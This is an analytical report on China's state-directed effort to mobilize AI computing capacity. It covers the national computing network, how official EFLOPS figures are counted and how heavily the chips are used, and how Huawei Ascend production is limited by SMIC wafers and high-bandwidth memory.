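# State-Directed Computing and the Mobilization of AI Capacity in China

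## What China is trying to mobilize, and who directs it

State-directed computing in China is the government's effort to turn scattered data centres, domestic chips, cheap electricity and private AI companies into capacity that the whole country can use for artificial intelligence. It includes building data centres, a project to connect them and schedule work among them (the national integrated computing power network, or national computing network), a push to make chips at home, and subsidies for companies that rent computing time. In 2026 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, put the network on the same list of infrastructure priorities as power grids and water.

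The effort raises the question of how fast a government can turn power, land, engineers and many second-rate or idle chips into capacity for advanced AI. Official figures suggest that it can do so very fast. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) that the country's "intelligent" (that is, AI) computing capacity was 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, 177 percent more than a year before. One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second, but how much computing that represents depends on the number format.

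Such figures measure existing machines, which at least one Chinese insider thinks is the wrong thing to count. Liu Yunjie is chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, a network research centre that Jiangsu province and the city of Nanjing set up. In October 2026 he wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* (translated by Ginger River Review) that China's total capacity ranks second in the world, but that its size does not guarantee a lead in using it.

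### From idle resources to usable compute

Compute means the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Latent capacity is what a country has but does not yet use for advanced AI, such as idle servers, spare power or civilian engineers. Mobilized capacity is compute that a given user can put to work on a given task now.

The gap between installed computing capacity and what developers can use may stay wide even where construction is fast. Qingyang, a city in the north-western province of Gansu, had no large server halls in 2021, when it became the site of a national computing hub. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110 EFLOPS, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). How much of that capacity a model developer in Shanghai could book at short notice depends on the chips in the halls and the developer's job.

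The chips that matter are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series, which are designed for AI calculations. An accelerator works only as fast as data reaches it, so the best ones use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that delivers data quickly. A country can therefore make plenty of processors and still run short of accelerators because it lacks HBM.

Training builds a model, and inference runs it to answer requests. A country with many weak, scattered chips can mobilize them much more easily for inference than for frontier training. Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to work on one calculation and continually exchange results, so a slow chip or link delays the rest. Inference mostly consists of separate requests, so a modest cluster of older chips can handle its share without waiting for other clusters.

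Zhang Xianghong, who heads a national working group on data-infrastructure standards, told People's Daily that remote surgery needs the equivalent of an emergency lane, while the training of large models can wait in line. He is right about the delay between a user and a data centre, but training tolerates much less delay between the accelerators that share a run. Pooling (making separately owned or located compute available to users as one supply) has to overcome this second kind of delay if several sites are to train one model.

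Liu nonetheless argues for pooling. He says China cannot copy the West's chip-led route because it is still catching up in advanced chips and faces a foreign technology blockade, so it should use better networks to combine what it has into one immense computer. Pooling helps where accelerators are idle or a job is too big for any one site, but if the good accelerators already run at full load, connecting them adds no capacity.

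### Who sets the targets and who builds

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's top economic planner, decides the overall layout of computing infrastructure, which currently centres on eight national hubs, and coordinates the other ministries. Its spokesperson Li Chao said in May 2026 that the commission would break its infrastructure targets down into annual tasks with timelines, according to Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization*. In August the commission was still studying a "2+3+N" mechanism to bring together two grid companies, three telecom operators and an open number of computing firms, according to *發改委：加快投放資金，推動「六張網」「兩重」建設*, a report by the Hong Kong financial wire etnet.

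The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms and electronics and is usually the source of the numbers. Its telecom plan for 2026–2030 targets 9,800 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2030 and more use of domestic chips, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*. If the ministry measures both figures the same way, the target is about four and a half times the June 2026 figure, which implies growth of roughly 40 percent a year. China had just reported growth of 177 percent, so the target looks more like a minimum than a demand for extra effort. The ministry also oversees supply. In September 2026 it and the NDRC issued a plan for electronics manufacturing that includes a push on every stage of integrated-circuit production, according to *中国计划到2030年算力供给能力实现大幅增长* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

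The National Data Administration opened in 2023 under the NDRC. It mainly handles the rules for trading and sharing data, but it is also responsible for connecting the data centres. Cheng's *China to speed up development of nationwide computing network* (2026) reported that the network was near the top of the agency's work plan for the year. The agency repeated the commitment in a five-year action plan that November, according to Yicai's *国家数据局组织实施数字经济发展“十五五”行动计划* (2026). The agency is also preparing a national platform to monitor computing resources and schedule work on them.

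It is still unsettled who will do the scheduling. Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks* summarizes a November 2026 roadmap in which the MIIT, the NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator) jointly called for a single national monitoring and scheduling platform. But a few months earlier, Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily that it was not yet clear from practice whether the country needs a unified scheduling authority at all, or how the parties would share the proceeds.

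Provincial and city governments control land and construction permits, pay many of the subsidies, and compete with one another for projects using whatever advantages they have. Langfang, in Hebei province, offers proximity to Beijing, about an hour's drive away, and has 36 data centres, whose customers include Huawei and the retailer JD.com, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei with little scientific base, offers a cool climate and hydropower.

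The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, own the long-distance fibre and build data centres. China Mobile's Hubei subsidiary alone has 27 municipal data centres and 42 computing nodes in operation or under construction, and it is trying to bring other owners' idle machines under the same management. Huawei, a private company with close ties to state industrial policy, designs the Ascend accelerators that Chinese planners hope will replace Nvidia's, so it supplies the programme as well as renting space in it.

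Private AI companies are the users the effort needs most. The larger ones, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, build and run their own clouds. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are smaller firms known for their models. Xinhua reported that by mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia, a northern region with cheap wind and solar power, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan (about 29 billion dollars). NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi described the AI firms' large open models as a success of the first half of 2026 and said that developers were adapting domestic models and chips to each other faster, as 黃 reported in *發改委：加快推動國家人工智能應用中試基地布局建設*.

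The centre sets the direction and others do most of the building, and officials describe the arrangement in much the same way. Li Chao said in June 2026 that market forces would play the "decisive role" in constructing the network while the NDRC coordinated and guided; the state news site China.com.cn covered the briefing in *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). In July Jiang Yi cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan (about 580 billion dollars) in new direct investment in the network over 2026–2030, and said that companies make most such investment. The site's report, *国家发改委回应“六张网”建设* (2026), attributes the estimate only to "relevant institutions". In China, "companies" includes state-owned operators as well as private firms, so company investment is not always made for profit alone.

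### How the policy and the controls developed

Chinese policy developed alongside US and allied export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools to China.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | China launches East Data, West Computing, which steers data-centre construction to eight national hubs, several of them in the west. |
| October 2022 | The US Commerce Department restricts sales to China of the most advanced accelerators and of tools for making advanced chips. |
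| October 2023 | The department rewrites its performance limits, which now also catch the slower accelerators that Nvidia had designed for China. |
| December 2024 | The department adds high-bandwidth memory and further chipmaking tools. |
| April–July 2025 | Washington demands licences for Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, then agrees to grant them. |
| January 2026 | Washington opens case-by-case licensing for the stronger H200. |
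| 2026 | The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) begins. |
| April 2026 | The Chinese leadership adopts the "six networks" infrastructure programme, with computing as one of the six. |
| October 2026 | The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issue guidelines on "new quality productive forces". |

East Data, West Computing began eight months before the first broad American chip controls, so it cannot have started as a response to them. It was originally a response to geography, because demand for computing is concentrated in the crowded east, while land and power are cheaper in the west. The controls gave the programme a second purpose, and by 2026 Liu could present the same hubs and cables as a way around the chip shortage and as a matter of national security. The shortage depends partly on American rules, which have loosened at times and which Chinese planners do not control.

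The 15th Five-Year Plan continues the western programme and adds the national computing network as a goal. The six networks decision then tied computing to the infrastructure it depends on. The other five networks are water, power grids, telecommunications, urban underground pipes and logistics. According to The Straits Times' *Six Networks*, China had never before put its biggest infrastructure projects into a single programme, and coordination between departments is among the main difficulties. The newspaper cited an estimate of more than 26 trillion yuan by the brokerage China Securities. Computing's 4 trillion would be part of that sum, and less than the roughly 5 trillion that the NDRC expects for the grid alone. The government also wants the spending to support domestic demand in a slowing economy, a motive that has little to do with AI. That may bring money in quickly, but there is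 no assurance that it will go where AI developers need it.

### The guidelines of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the Central Committee and the State Council issued their opinions on developing new quality productive forces, President Xi Jinping's term for growth from technology and higher productivity. Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026) contains the full text. An NDRC official described the document as 19 tasks for the five-year plan period, according to The National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces*. Computing takes up parts of two tasks, and the rest range from grain production to "patient capital" (money investors commit to young technology firms for years).

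Item 9 requires implementing the East Data, West Computing project, building the national computing network and a national blockchain network, and clarifying property rights in data. Item 10 requires a stronger supply of compute, algorithms and data, breakthroughs in AI theory and core technology, and wide use of AI across industries. It also requires systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

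Other items affect computing less directly. Officials are to use the "new nationwide system", a state-led concentration of resources on chosen technologies, to overcome bottlenecks in key industries. Capable private companies may lead major national research tasks, and company projects that fit strategic needs can become national projects. These two provisions let the central government enlist firms it does not own.

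The text sets no compute target, network budget or completion date. It is also not law. The National Law Review's *China Issues “Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation* explained, in discussing a companion document from later that month, that documents of this class convey policy direction without the binding force of a statute or regulation.

It is enforced through the Party hierarchy instead. The final section puts the NDRC and the Party's central economic policy office in charge of planning, monitoring, and coordination across regions and departments. It also says people will be held accountable for major losses from blind or herd investment, the point Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* led with. An official may therefore be punished for building a useless data centre, but the text includes no penalty for building too little.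 A week later Xi visited the computing hub at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, where, as Ginger River Review noted, he praised its growth and warned against disorderly expansion. By then the leadership seems to have worried at least as much about waste as about pace.

Turning the idle resources into a working AI model takes several steps. Someone has to make or buy the chips, then find sites with electricity and raise the money to equip them. A network has to connect the sites, some mechanism has to allocate computing time, and users need software that runs on the machines they get. A failure at any step holds back the later ones. For example, accelerators that no developer can use raise the official total without adding to mobilized capacity.

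## How China counts its computing power, and how much of it is used

The 2,185 EFLOPS that the MIIT reported for June 2026 is a sum of theoretical peak speeds. For each type of accelerator, the method multiplies the number of chips that operators report by the chip's peak speed, then adds up the results nationwide. An accelerator therefore contributes the same amount whether it is training a model, idle for lack of a customer or switched off.

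### How operators' reports become a national total

Operators supply the raw data. For its 2024 count, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization gave companies a week to enter every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks in a national online register (*上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知*, 2025). In these statistics, a standard rack means 2.5 kilowatts of power.

*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes the rest of the procedure. Operators report quarterly, and the statisticians convert different chips to a common measure of peak performance. Inspectors visit at least a tenth of the machine rooms, and provincial telecom regulators check electricity and traffic meters. Li, Liu and their colleagues work for KunlunMeta Research, a Shanghai firm that promotes its own unit for metering compute, so they have an interest in finding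 fault with the official method. Still, they are right that no one can use a quarterly sum of peaks to decide where to run a job today.

The checks should catch a data centre that does not exist or draws no power. They are less likely to catch an operator that reports better chips than it owns or keeps its machines busy with pointless work. Finer metering might help. Li and colleagues cite an experiment that used power draw alone to distinguish training, inference and other work on Nvidia H200s, with 97 percent accuracy. The ministry has been automating its monitoring, according to a July report by Xinhua (2026). In September the ministry announced that coordinated monitoring now covered the whole country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Neither announcement included a figure for how heavily the chips are used.

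The conversion to peak speed matters because accelerators differ so much in speed. Chip speeds are usually given in TFLOPS, and a million TFLOPS make one EFLOPS. By the specifications that Li and colleagues collected, 10,000 H100s count as 9.9 EFLOPS, 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B as about 3.8, and 10,000 of the H20s that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market as 1.5. Huawei has never published the 910B's speed, so the figure for that chip is an outside estimate. A "10,000-card cluster", a common unit in Chinese announcements, can therefore be a very large machine or a fairly modest one.

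### Which number format the total uses

AI chips can calculate at several levels of precision. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits and FP16 in 16. FP16 is less exact, but it is good enough for most AI work and much faster. An H100 is roughly fifteen times as fast in FP16 as in ordinary FP32.

Li and colleagues write that the national statistics use FP32, which fits the older figures. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) labels the country's total of 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 as FP32. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the MIIT classed 90 of those 280 EFLOPS as intelligent. But the published AI total uses FP16. Xinhua's July 2026 report gives the new total as "2185EFLOPS（FP16）", and Xinhua had put the same label on the total for the end of 2025. The mismatch is probably because Li and colleagues relied on a 2023 action plan and the public summaries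 of two standards issued in 2026.

If the total were measured in FP32, it would equal about 33 million H100s, which is implausible for a country that has been under chip export controls since 2022. Measured in FP16, it equals about 2.2 million.

The ministry seems to have changed number formats in the first half of 2025. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reported the ministry's figure for June of that year as 788 EFLOPS. The 177 percent growth to June 2026 is measured from that figure, so the 788 must be in FP16 too. Some official accounts missed the change. The Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) compared the 788 with the 90 of six months earlier and called the difference a significant increase. Most of that apparent ninefold growth probably comes from the change of format.

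Readers can make the same mistake with the 2023 action plan. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the plan's target for 2025 is more than 300 EFLOPS in total, with 35 percent, or about 105 EFLOPS, for intelligent computing. A reader who compares that 105 EFLOPS with the 2026 figure would wrongly conclude that China beat its AI target twentyfold.

| Date | AI capacity (EFLOPS) | Source of the count | Format |
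|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | MIIT | FP32 |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | FP16, by inference |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | FP16 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | FP16, by inference |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | FP16, by inference |

The last two rows describe the same month. The higher count, about 10 percent above the ministry's, came from the head of a state data institute at an industry fair in August, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), a minor news site. The gap of 215 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, so the last digits of either number mean little. A year earlier the official counts had nearly agreed, with China Daily (2025) reporting a figure of 780 EFLOPS from the head of the National Data Administration.

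The growth rate also needs to be read with care. The ministry counted 1,882 EFLOPS in March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and capacity rose 16 percent from then to June. That is still very fast, but a year at that pace would bring growth of about 82 percent, less than half the headline rate. An old data centre that registers for the first time also raises the total, just as a new one does.

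### What the total amounts to in H100s

H100-equivalents express computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. One H100 reaches 989 TFLOPS in FP16, or about a thousandth of an EFLOPS, so 2,185 EFLOPS is roughly 2.2 million H100-equivalents on paper.

This step assumes that operators report "dense" peaks, the ordinary kind, which is what the 989 figure measures. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" peak, twice as high, which the chip reaches only when it can skip half the numbers in a calculation. The FP16 label doesn't show which peak an operator has reported. If all operators used sparse peaks, the national total would fall to 1.1 million H100-equivalents before any other correction.

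The table below applies three illustrative discounts to the dense figure. Each is based on a number that describes something narrower or broader than China's AI chips.

| Step | Assumption | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|
| Paper total | Dense FP16, 989 TFLOPS per H100 | 2.2 million |
| Remove servers not yet installed | 71.4 percent of racks are full | 1.6 million |
| Remove idle chips | 68 percent at work, or 30 percent in a bad case | 1.1 million, or 470,000 |
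| Remove chips unsuited to large training runs | Half of the working chips are suitable | 540,000, or 240,000 |

The first discount uses the ministry's national rate for filled racks, which includes ordinary data centres, and it may not apply here. Li and colleagues say the conversion covers planned and unfinished capacity as well as running machines. If so, some discount is right. But if the published total already counts only installed chips, the discount removes uninstalled capacity a second time, and the last row should read 750,000 or 330,000.

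Alibaba, one of China's best operators, had assigned 68 percent of its accelerators to jobs, leaving the rest idle. At a poorly used centre in western China, the share in use was at most 30 percent.

The final step is the weakest. China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each in June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026). At 10,000 cards per site, they would hold 520,000 cards. That would be 9 percent of national capacity if all the cards were Ascend 910Bs, or 24 percent if all were H100s. Half of national capacity is therefore a generous estimate unless many of the sites are far larger than the minimum.

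The result estimates how much computing power might be in use in large training clusters at a given moment. China could use more than this, because working chips that are idle at that moment remain available.

A count based on peak speed also doesn't show which chips make up an H100 equivalent. Matching one H100 on paper takes 2.6 Ascend 910Bs, and using more chips means more links between them, which can slow a training run. For inference, the count can understate a chip's usefulness. An H20 counts as 15 percent of an H100, yet it reads its memory faster (4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350), and memory speed often limits how quickly a model produces an answer. KunlunMeta's internal tests, which outsiders cannot repeat, rated the 910B at 0.74 of an H100 across a mix of tasks, while KunlunMeta's formula gave 0.51 from the specifications.

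### Estimates from equipment sales

One way to check these figures is to count servers sold instead of data centers. A report by the market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, which the journalist Gu summarized in February 2025, put China's AI capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024, up 74.1 percent, and forecast 1,037.3 EFLOPS for 2025. If both figures are in FP16, they equal about 730,000 and 1.05 million H100-equivalents. Inspur has a commercial interest in the estimate because it sells servers, but the estimate does not depend on what local operators tell the ministry.

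It also supports the idea that the ministry changed its unit. The official figure of 788 for June 2025, unlike the official figure of 90, looks like a normal increase from 725 for the whole of 2024.

The two series then diverge. The National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 is 53 percent above IDC's forecast. Buyers may have bought more than IDC expected, or the register may have taken in more existing or planned sites, which would inflate the growth without any new chips. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but the number of new chips available to China can help to do so, at least partly.

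Estimates of China's share of the world's compute are harder to use. CAICT, a research institute under the MIIT, published two totals for 2023 in its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025). It counted 230 EFLOPS in facilities and 435 EFLOPS in equipment shipped over six years, and put the second figure at 31 percent of the world total. The higher figure includes machines outside registered data centres, and probably some that their owners had already retired.

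The 31 percent share includes ordinary servers, which made up about a third of the Chinese total, so it does not show that China had nearly a third of the world's advanced AI compute. CAICT is also not independent of the ministry. The share is old, too. If 435 EFLOPS was 31 percent of the world total, that total was about 1,400 EFLOPS, less than China alone claimed by the end of 2025, though the two figures may use different formats. Calculating a current share would require counting the rest of the world's compute in the same format and with the same rules about planned and idle machines. The official claim that China ranks second is easier to accept, since it requires only that every country except the United States has less.

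### Empty racks and idle chips

Official reports often cite a "rack utilization rate", which was 71.4 percent in June 2026. The Chinese term, *shangjialü*, means the share of rack capacity that has servers in it, whether or not those servers are being used.

The figures from individual sites are worse. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article by Irene and Nick, retells a report by the state-run Science and Technology Daily about a centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city. Less than half of its racks were full, and the servers in them ran at under 30 percent of capacity, so the centre was using less than 15 percent of the computing power it could hold. Running it still cost more than 30 million yuan (about 4.4 million dollars) a year.

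The same newspaper counted nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation in late 2024 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. It complained that centres were being built without regard to need. If half of the additional centres opened, China would have more than twice as many as it had in late 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*, published after the central government endorsed computing vouchers in December 2024, likewise put the load at some data centres at 20–30 percent.

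None of this gives a national average. Journalists look for the worst cases, and the ChinaTalk account does not name the western centre. But CAICT reached a similar judgement in November 2025. Its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025) says that use varied widely between AI computing centres, and singles out those built by local governments or state investment companies as needing to improve.

Private operators have idle chips too, for different reasons. A study of Alibaba's clusters, cited by Li and colleagues, tracked 155,410 accelerators across 81 business units for six months. Only 68 percent were assigned to jobs, though demand was high. Some of the rest were in servers with too few ordinary processors to support them, some were in the wrong part of the network for the waiting jobs, and the company held others in reserve. A scheduling method called SpotGPU raised the share to 93 percent. The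 same increase across the whole fleet would put nearly 39,000 more accelerators to work without new purchases. Assigned chips may still spend time waiting for data, so actual use was presumably below either figure.

### Whether the demand of 2026 filled the gap

Demand for inference then grew rapidly. Chinese models processed more than 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day in March 2026, over a thousand times as many as two years earlier, according to Guiyang Daily (2026). By July, Xinhua put the daily number at several hundred trillion.

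A rough calculation shows how much hardware that might occupy. A model performs about two calculations per token for each parameter (adjustable number) it uses. If the average model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, 140 trillion tokens a day require about 97 EFLOPS of continuous arithmetic, or 5 percent of the official capacity in March. Accelerators reach only part of their peak speed in practice, and if they ran at a quarter of it, the work would occupy about 21 percent of capacity. Smaller models would reduce this share, and uneven traffic would raise it, since companies must have enough chips for the busiest hour. The estimate excludes training, which requires additional capacity.

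On these assumptions, inference alone could not have filled China's data centres in March. With two or three times as many tokens in July, it could have used around half of their capacity, which would be enough to cause a shortage of the better chips while poor sites were little used.

Reports from 2026 suggest that the market is uneven in this way. In March, the month of the token record, a newspaper under the MIIT listed the western hubs' problems. According to Irene and Nick's summary, some hubs still consisted mainly of general-purpose servers, eastern companies were reluctant to move their work so far away, and skilled staff were scarce. In September, CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, told an industry conference that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether people can find, schedule and use them.

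A good location helps attract customers even when the machines are unimpressive. KunlunMeta ran ten servers in Shanghai's Zhangjiang district with a mixture of Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and Muxi accelerators. Planners worry about such mixtures, but the company billed customers for 78 percent of the site's physical limit in its first month. The company supplied these figures, and ten servers are a tiny sample.

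The surge has probably put to use much of the idle capacity in usable chips near customers, but there is little sign that it has raised use at the remote, half-empty centres. A national average utilisation rate for chips, rather than racks, would settle the question, and the ministry's new monitoring system may be able to produce one.

### Which idle capacity could be mobilized

China's national trial platform for the computing network monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule work on 110 EFLOPS, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a Global Times report reprinted by CCPIT, a trade-promotion body. This is the official figure closest to mobilized capacity, and it means a central scheduler could then direct only about 7 percent of the capacity China claimed at the end of 2025. The figure understates what the country can use, because Alibaba,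 for example, does not need a state platform to run jobs on its own chips.

How much more capacity China could mobilize depends on the task. According to CAICT's 2025 report, training a large foundation model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end cards with at least one EFLOPS of capacity. Centres with around 100 PFLOPS are enough to train or adapt models of about ten billion parameters or fewer, and to run inference. Modern accelerators in small, idle centres are therefore a reserve for inference, if software runs on them and customers can reach them. Alibaba's stranded accelerators are a better reserve, because the company already has the users and engineers.

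Other machines add little usable reserve capacity. The general-purpose servers in some western hubs cannot replace accelerators. Hygon's K100, a Chinese accelerator, peaks at 24.5 TFLOPS, so matching one H100 would take 40 cards, and powering and wiring them would often cost more than their output is worth. Muxi's C500 is faster, but its plug-in card version has fast links only within groups of two or four cards. In an eight-card server, the groups must communicate over a slower path. Better scheduling can therefore give such chips separate small jobs but cannot make them suitable for frontier training.

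More than a quarter of China's racks are empty and provide no computing power. Until someone supplies accelerators, they offer only floor space and, where the grid connection is ready, electricity.

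## Chinese chip production and the orders to buy it

China increasingly has to make its own accelerators to fill its empty racks. Huawei designs more accelerators than any other Chinese company. It relies on different factories to make the processors, make the memory, and join the two. Meanwhile, the government has pushed a growing share of buyers towards Chinese chips. Government orders to buy these chips can take effect within weeks, but factories need months or years to increase output.

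### From wafer to server

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Ascend accelerators from silicon wafers, using lithography machines that project circuit patterns onto the wafers with light. Export controls keep the most advanced machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China, so SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet light. Its longer wavelength cannot print the finest details in one exposure, so SMIC splits each fine pattern into several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and may be slightly misaligned.

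SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, belongs to the "7 nm class", which is the name of a technology generation, not a measured length. It packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to a 2026 study of Huawei by the research institute Epoch AI. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC will fit about twice as many into each square millimetre of Rubin, Nvidia's next accelerator. Lee (2026) reported in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 found denser circuits than before, but much lower efficiency than foreign rivals achieve.

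The factory cuts the finished wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land at random, so a big die is more likely to catch one, and the yield falls exponentially as the area grows:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls as dies get larger by assuming that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect rate, only 18 percent of the dies for Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, would work, because each measures about 665 square millimetres. The Ascend 950 of 2026 has dies of about 400 square millimetres, and 35 percent of them would work. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get roughly three times as many working dies per wafer. That helps to explain why Huawei accepted a slower chip. On paper, the 950 is about half as fast as an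 H100, while the 910C is about four-fifths as fast.

The process is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with three months at TSMC for a similar process. If SMIC starts extra wafers in September to meet a shortage, the accelerators arrive the following May.

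Each of these Ascends has two logic dies, which do the calculating. A packaging company then mounts them beside the memory on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very dense wiring. HBM needs this arrangement because it sends data over thousands of short connections at once. One bad layer or joint can spoil a whole HBM stack, and a fault in the final package can waste working processors and memory. Huawei mounts the packages that pass testing on boards and installs the boards in servers.

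### The scarcest part sets the output

Each accelerator needs a fixed number of parts, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another:

accelerators = the lesser of (good dies ÷ dies per accelerator) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

In September 2025 the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis made a forecast that shows how much this matters. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of working memory, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. They reckoned that this was enough for 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs. A 910C takes two logic dies and, by their other figures, about eight stacks. Two million divided by eight is 250,000. (The upper end of the range implies a little under seven stacks per chip.)

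The same analysts thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, using at least 10 million good dies, if all of China's advanced logic capacity went to Ascends and memory were no obstacle. But at eight stacks per chip, the 2 million stacks of memory would have been enough for only 250,000 chips, leaving about 95 percent of the potential dies without memory. Doubling SMIC's output would not have helped without more memory. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, only 200,000 would work.

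Huawei seems to have done much better than that in 2026, mostly by using other memory. Epoch AI's median estimate for the year is 1.5 million Ascends, which matches Huawei's own forecast, as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the December 2024 controls took effect, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
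| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The largest number in the table is a reported production target, not a count of deliveries. The target reflects Huawei's clever compromise on memory. A model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer piece by piece, which requires constant reading from memory. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage, where slow memory does less harm, and saves HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second stage and training. Patel and colleagues correctly identified memory as the bottleneck, but they underrated this workaround when they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference.

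The forecast of 250,000 chips with Chinese HBM nearly matches the 240,000 in the table, but partly by coincidence. A 950DT has four memory stacks instead of eight, so 240,000 of them contain fewer than a million stacks. The estimate also covers only Huawei's share of Chinese HBM, and each 950DT has less computing power than a 910C.

Chips that use foreign HBM account for about 43 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's total for 2026, mainly because the 910C is the fastest chip on the list. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of this memory during the year, so Huawei would need another source to keep output steady in 2027.

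Memory is less clearly the limit for everyone else. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's limited advanced capacity as the more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia. For Huawei, this is hard to reconcile with the figures. At the yield worked out above, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table would need about 3,500 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Even at half that yield, Huawei's accelerators would use only 12 percent of that capacity.

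A smaller designer may still have trouble getting any of those wafers because SMIC also makes phone processors. Patel and colleagues thought these were better business, since small dies yield well. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. That figure includes its many older production lines, so it does not measure the shortage of 7 nm-class wafers. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* reports that in November SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, predicted a severe capacity crunch in 2027 that would last until at least the middle of 2028. If memory becomes easier to get in that period, wafers could become scarcer than memory.

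### Chinese HBM at the end of 2026

By late 2026, CXMT was close to producing advanced HBM but was not yet making it in volume. It had sent samples of its HBM3E, the generation used in many current Nvidia chips, to several Chinese accelerator designers and planned to begin limited production by the end of the year. Only 20–30 percent of its output met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. One person familiar with the tests said the memory performed more like the previous generation. These details come from unnamed sources in a Reuters report published by The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

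Tom's Hardware's November survey, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, concluded that no Chinese company could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT had supplied Huawei with older HBM3, but the survey describes this as sampling. A smaller firm, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, with no confirmed output.

This casts doubt on the 240,000 Ascends that Epoch AI assigned to Chinese HBM. Some 950DTs certainly exist. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster built on them opened in November in a southern coastal city and cost 1 billion yuan (about 150 million dollars). At the September price of about 250,000 yuan a card, the entire budget would have bought about 4,000 cards. Huawei calls the memory in both 950 models its own HBM but does not say who makes it.

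If all 240,000 failed to appear, Huawei's compute for 2026 would fall by only about 14 percent. The doubt matters much more for later years, because the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 depend on CXMT's growth.

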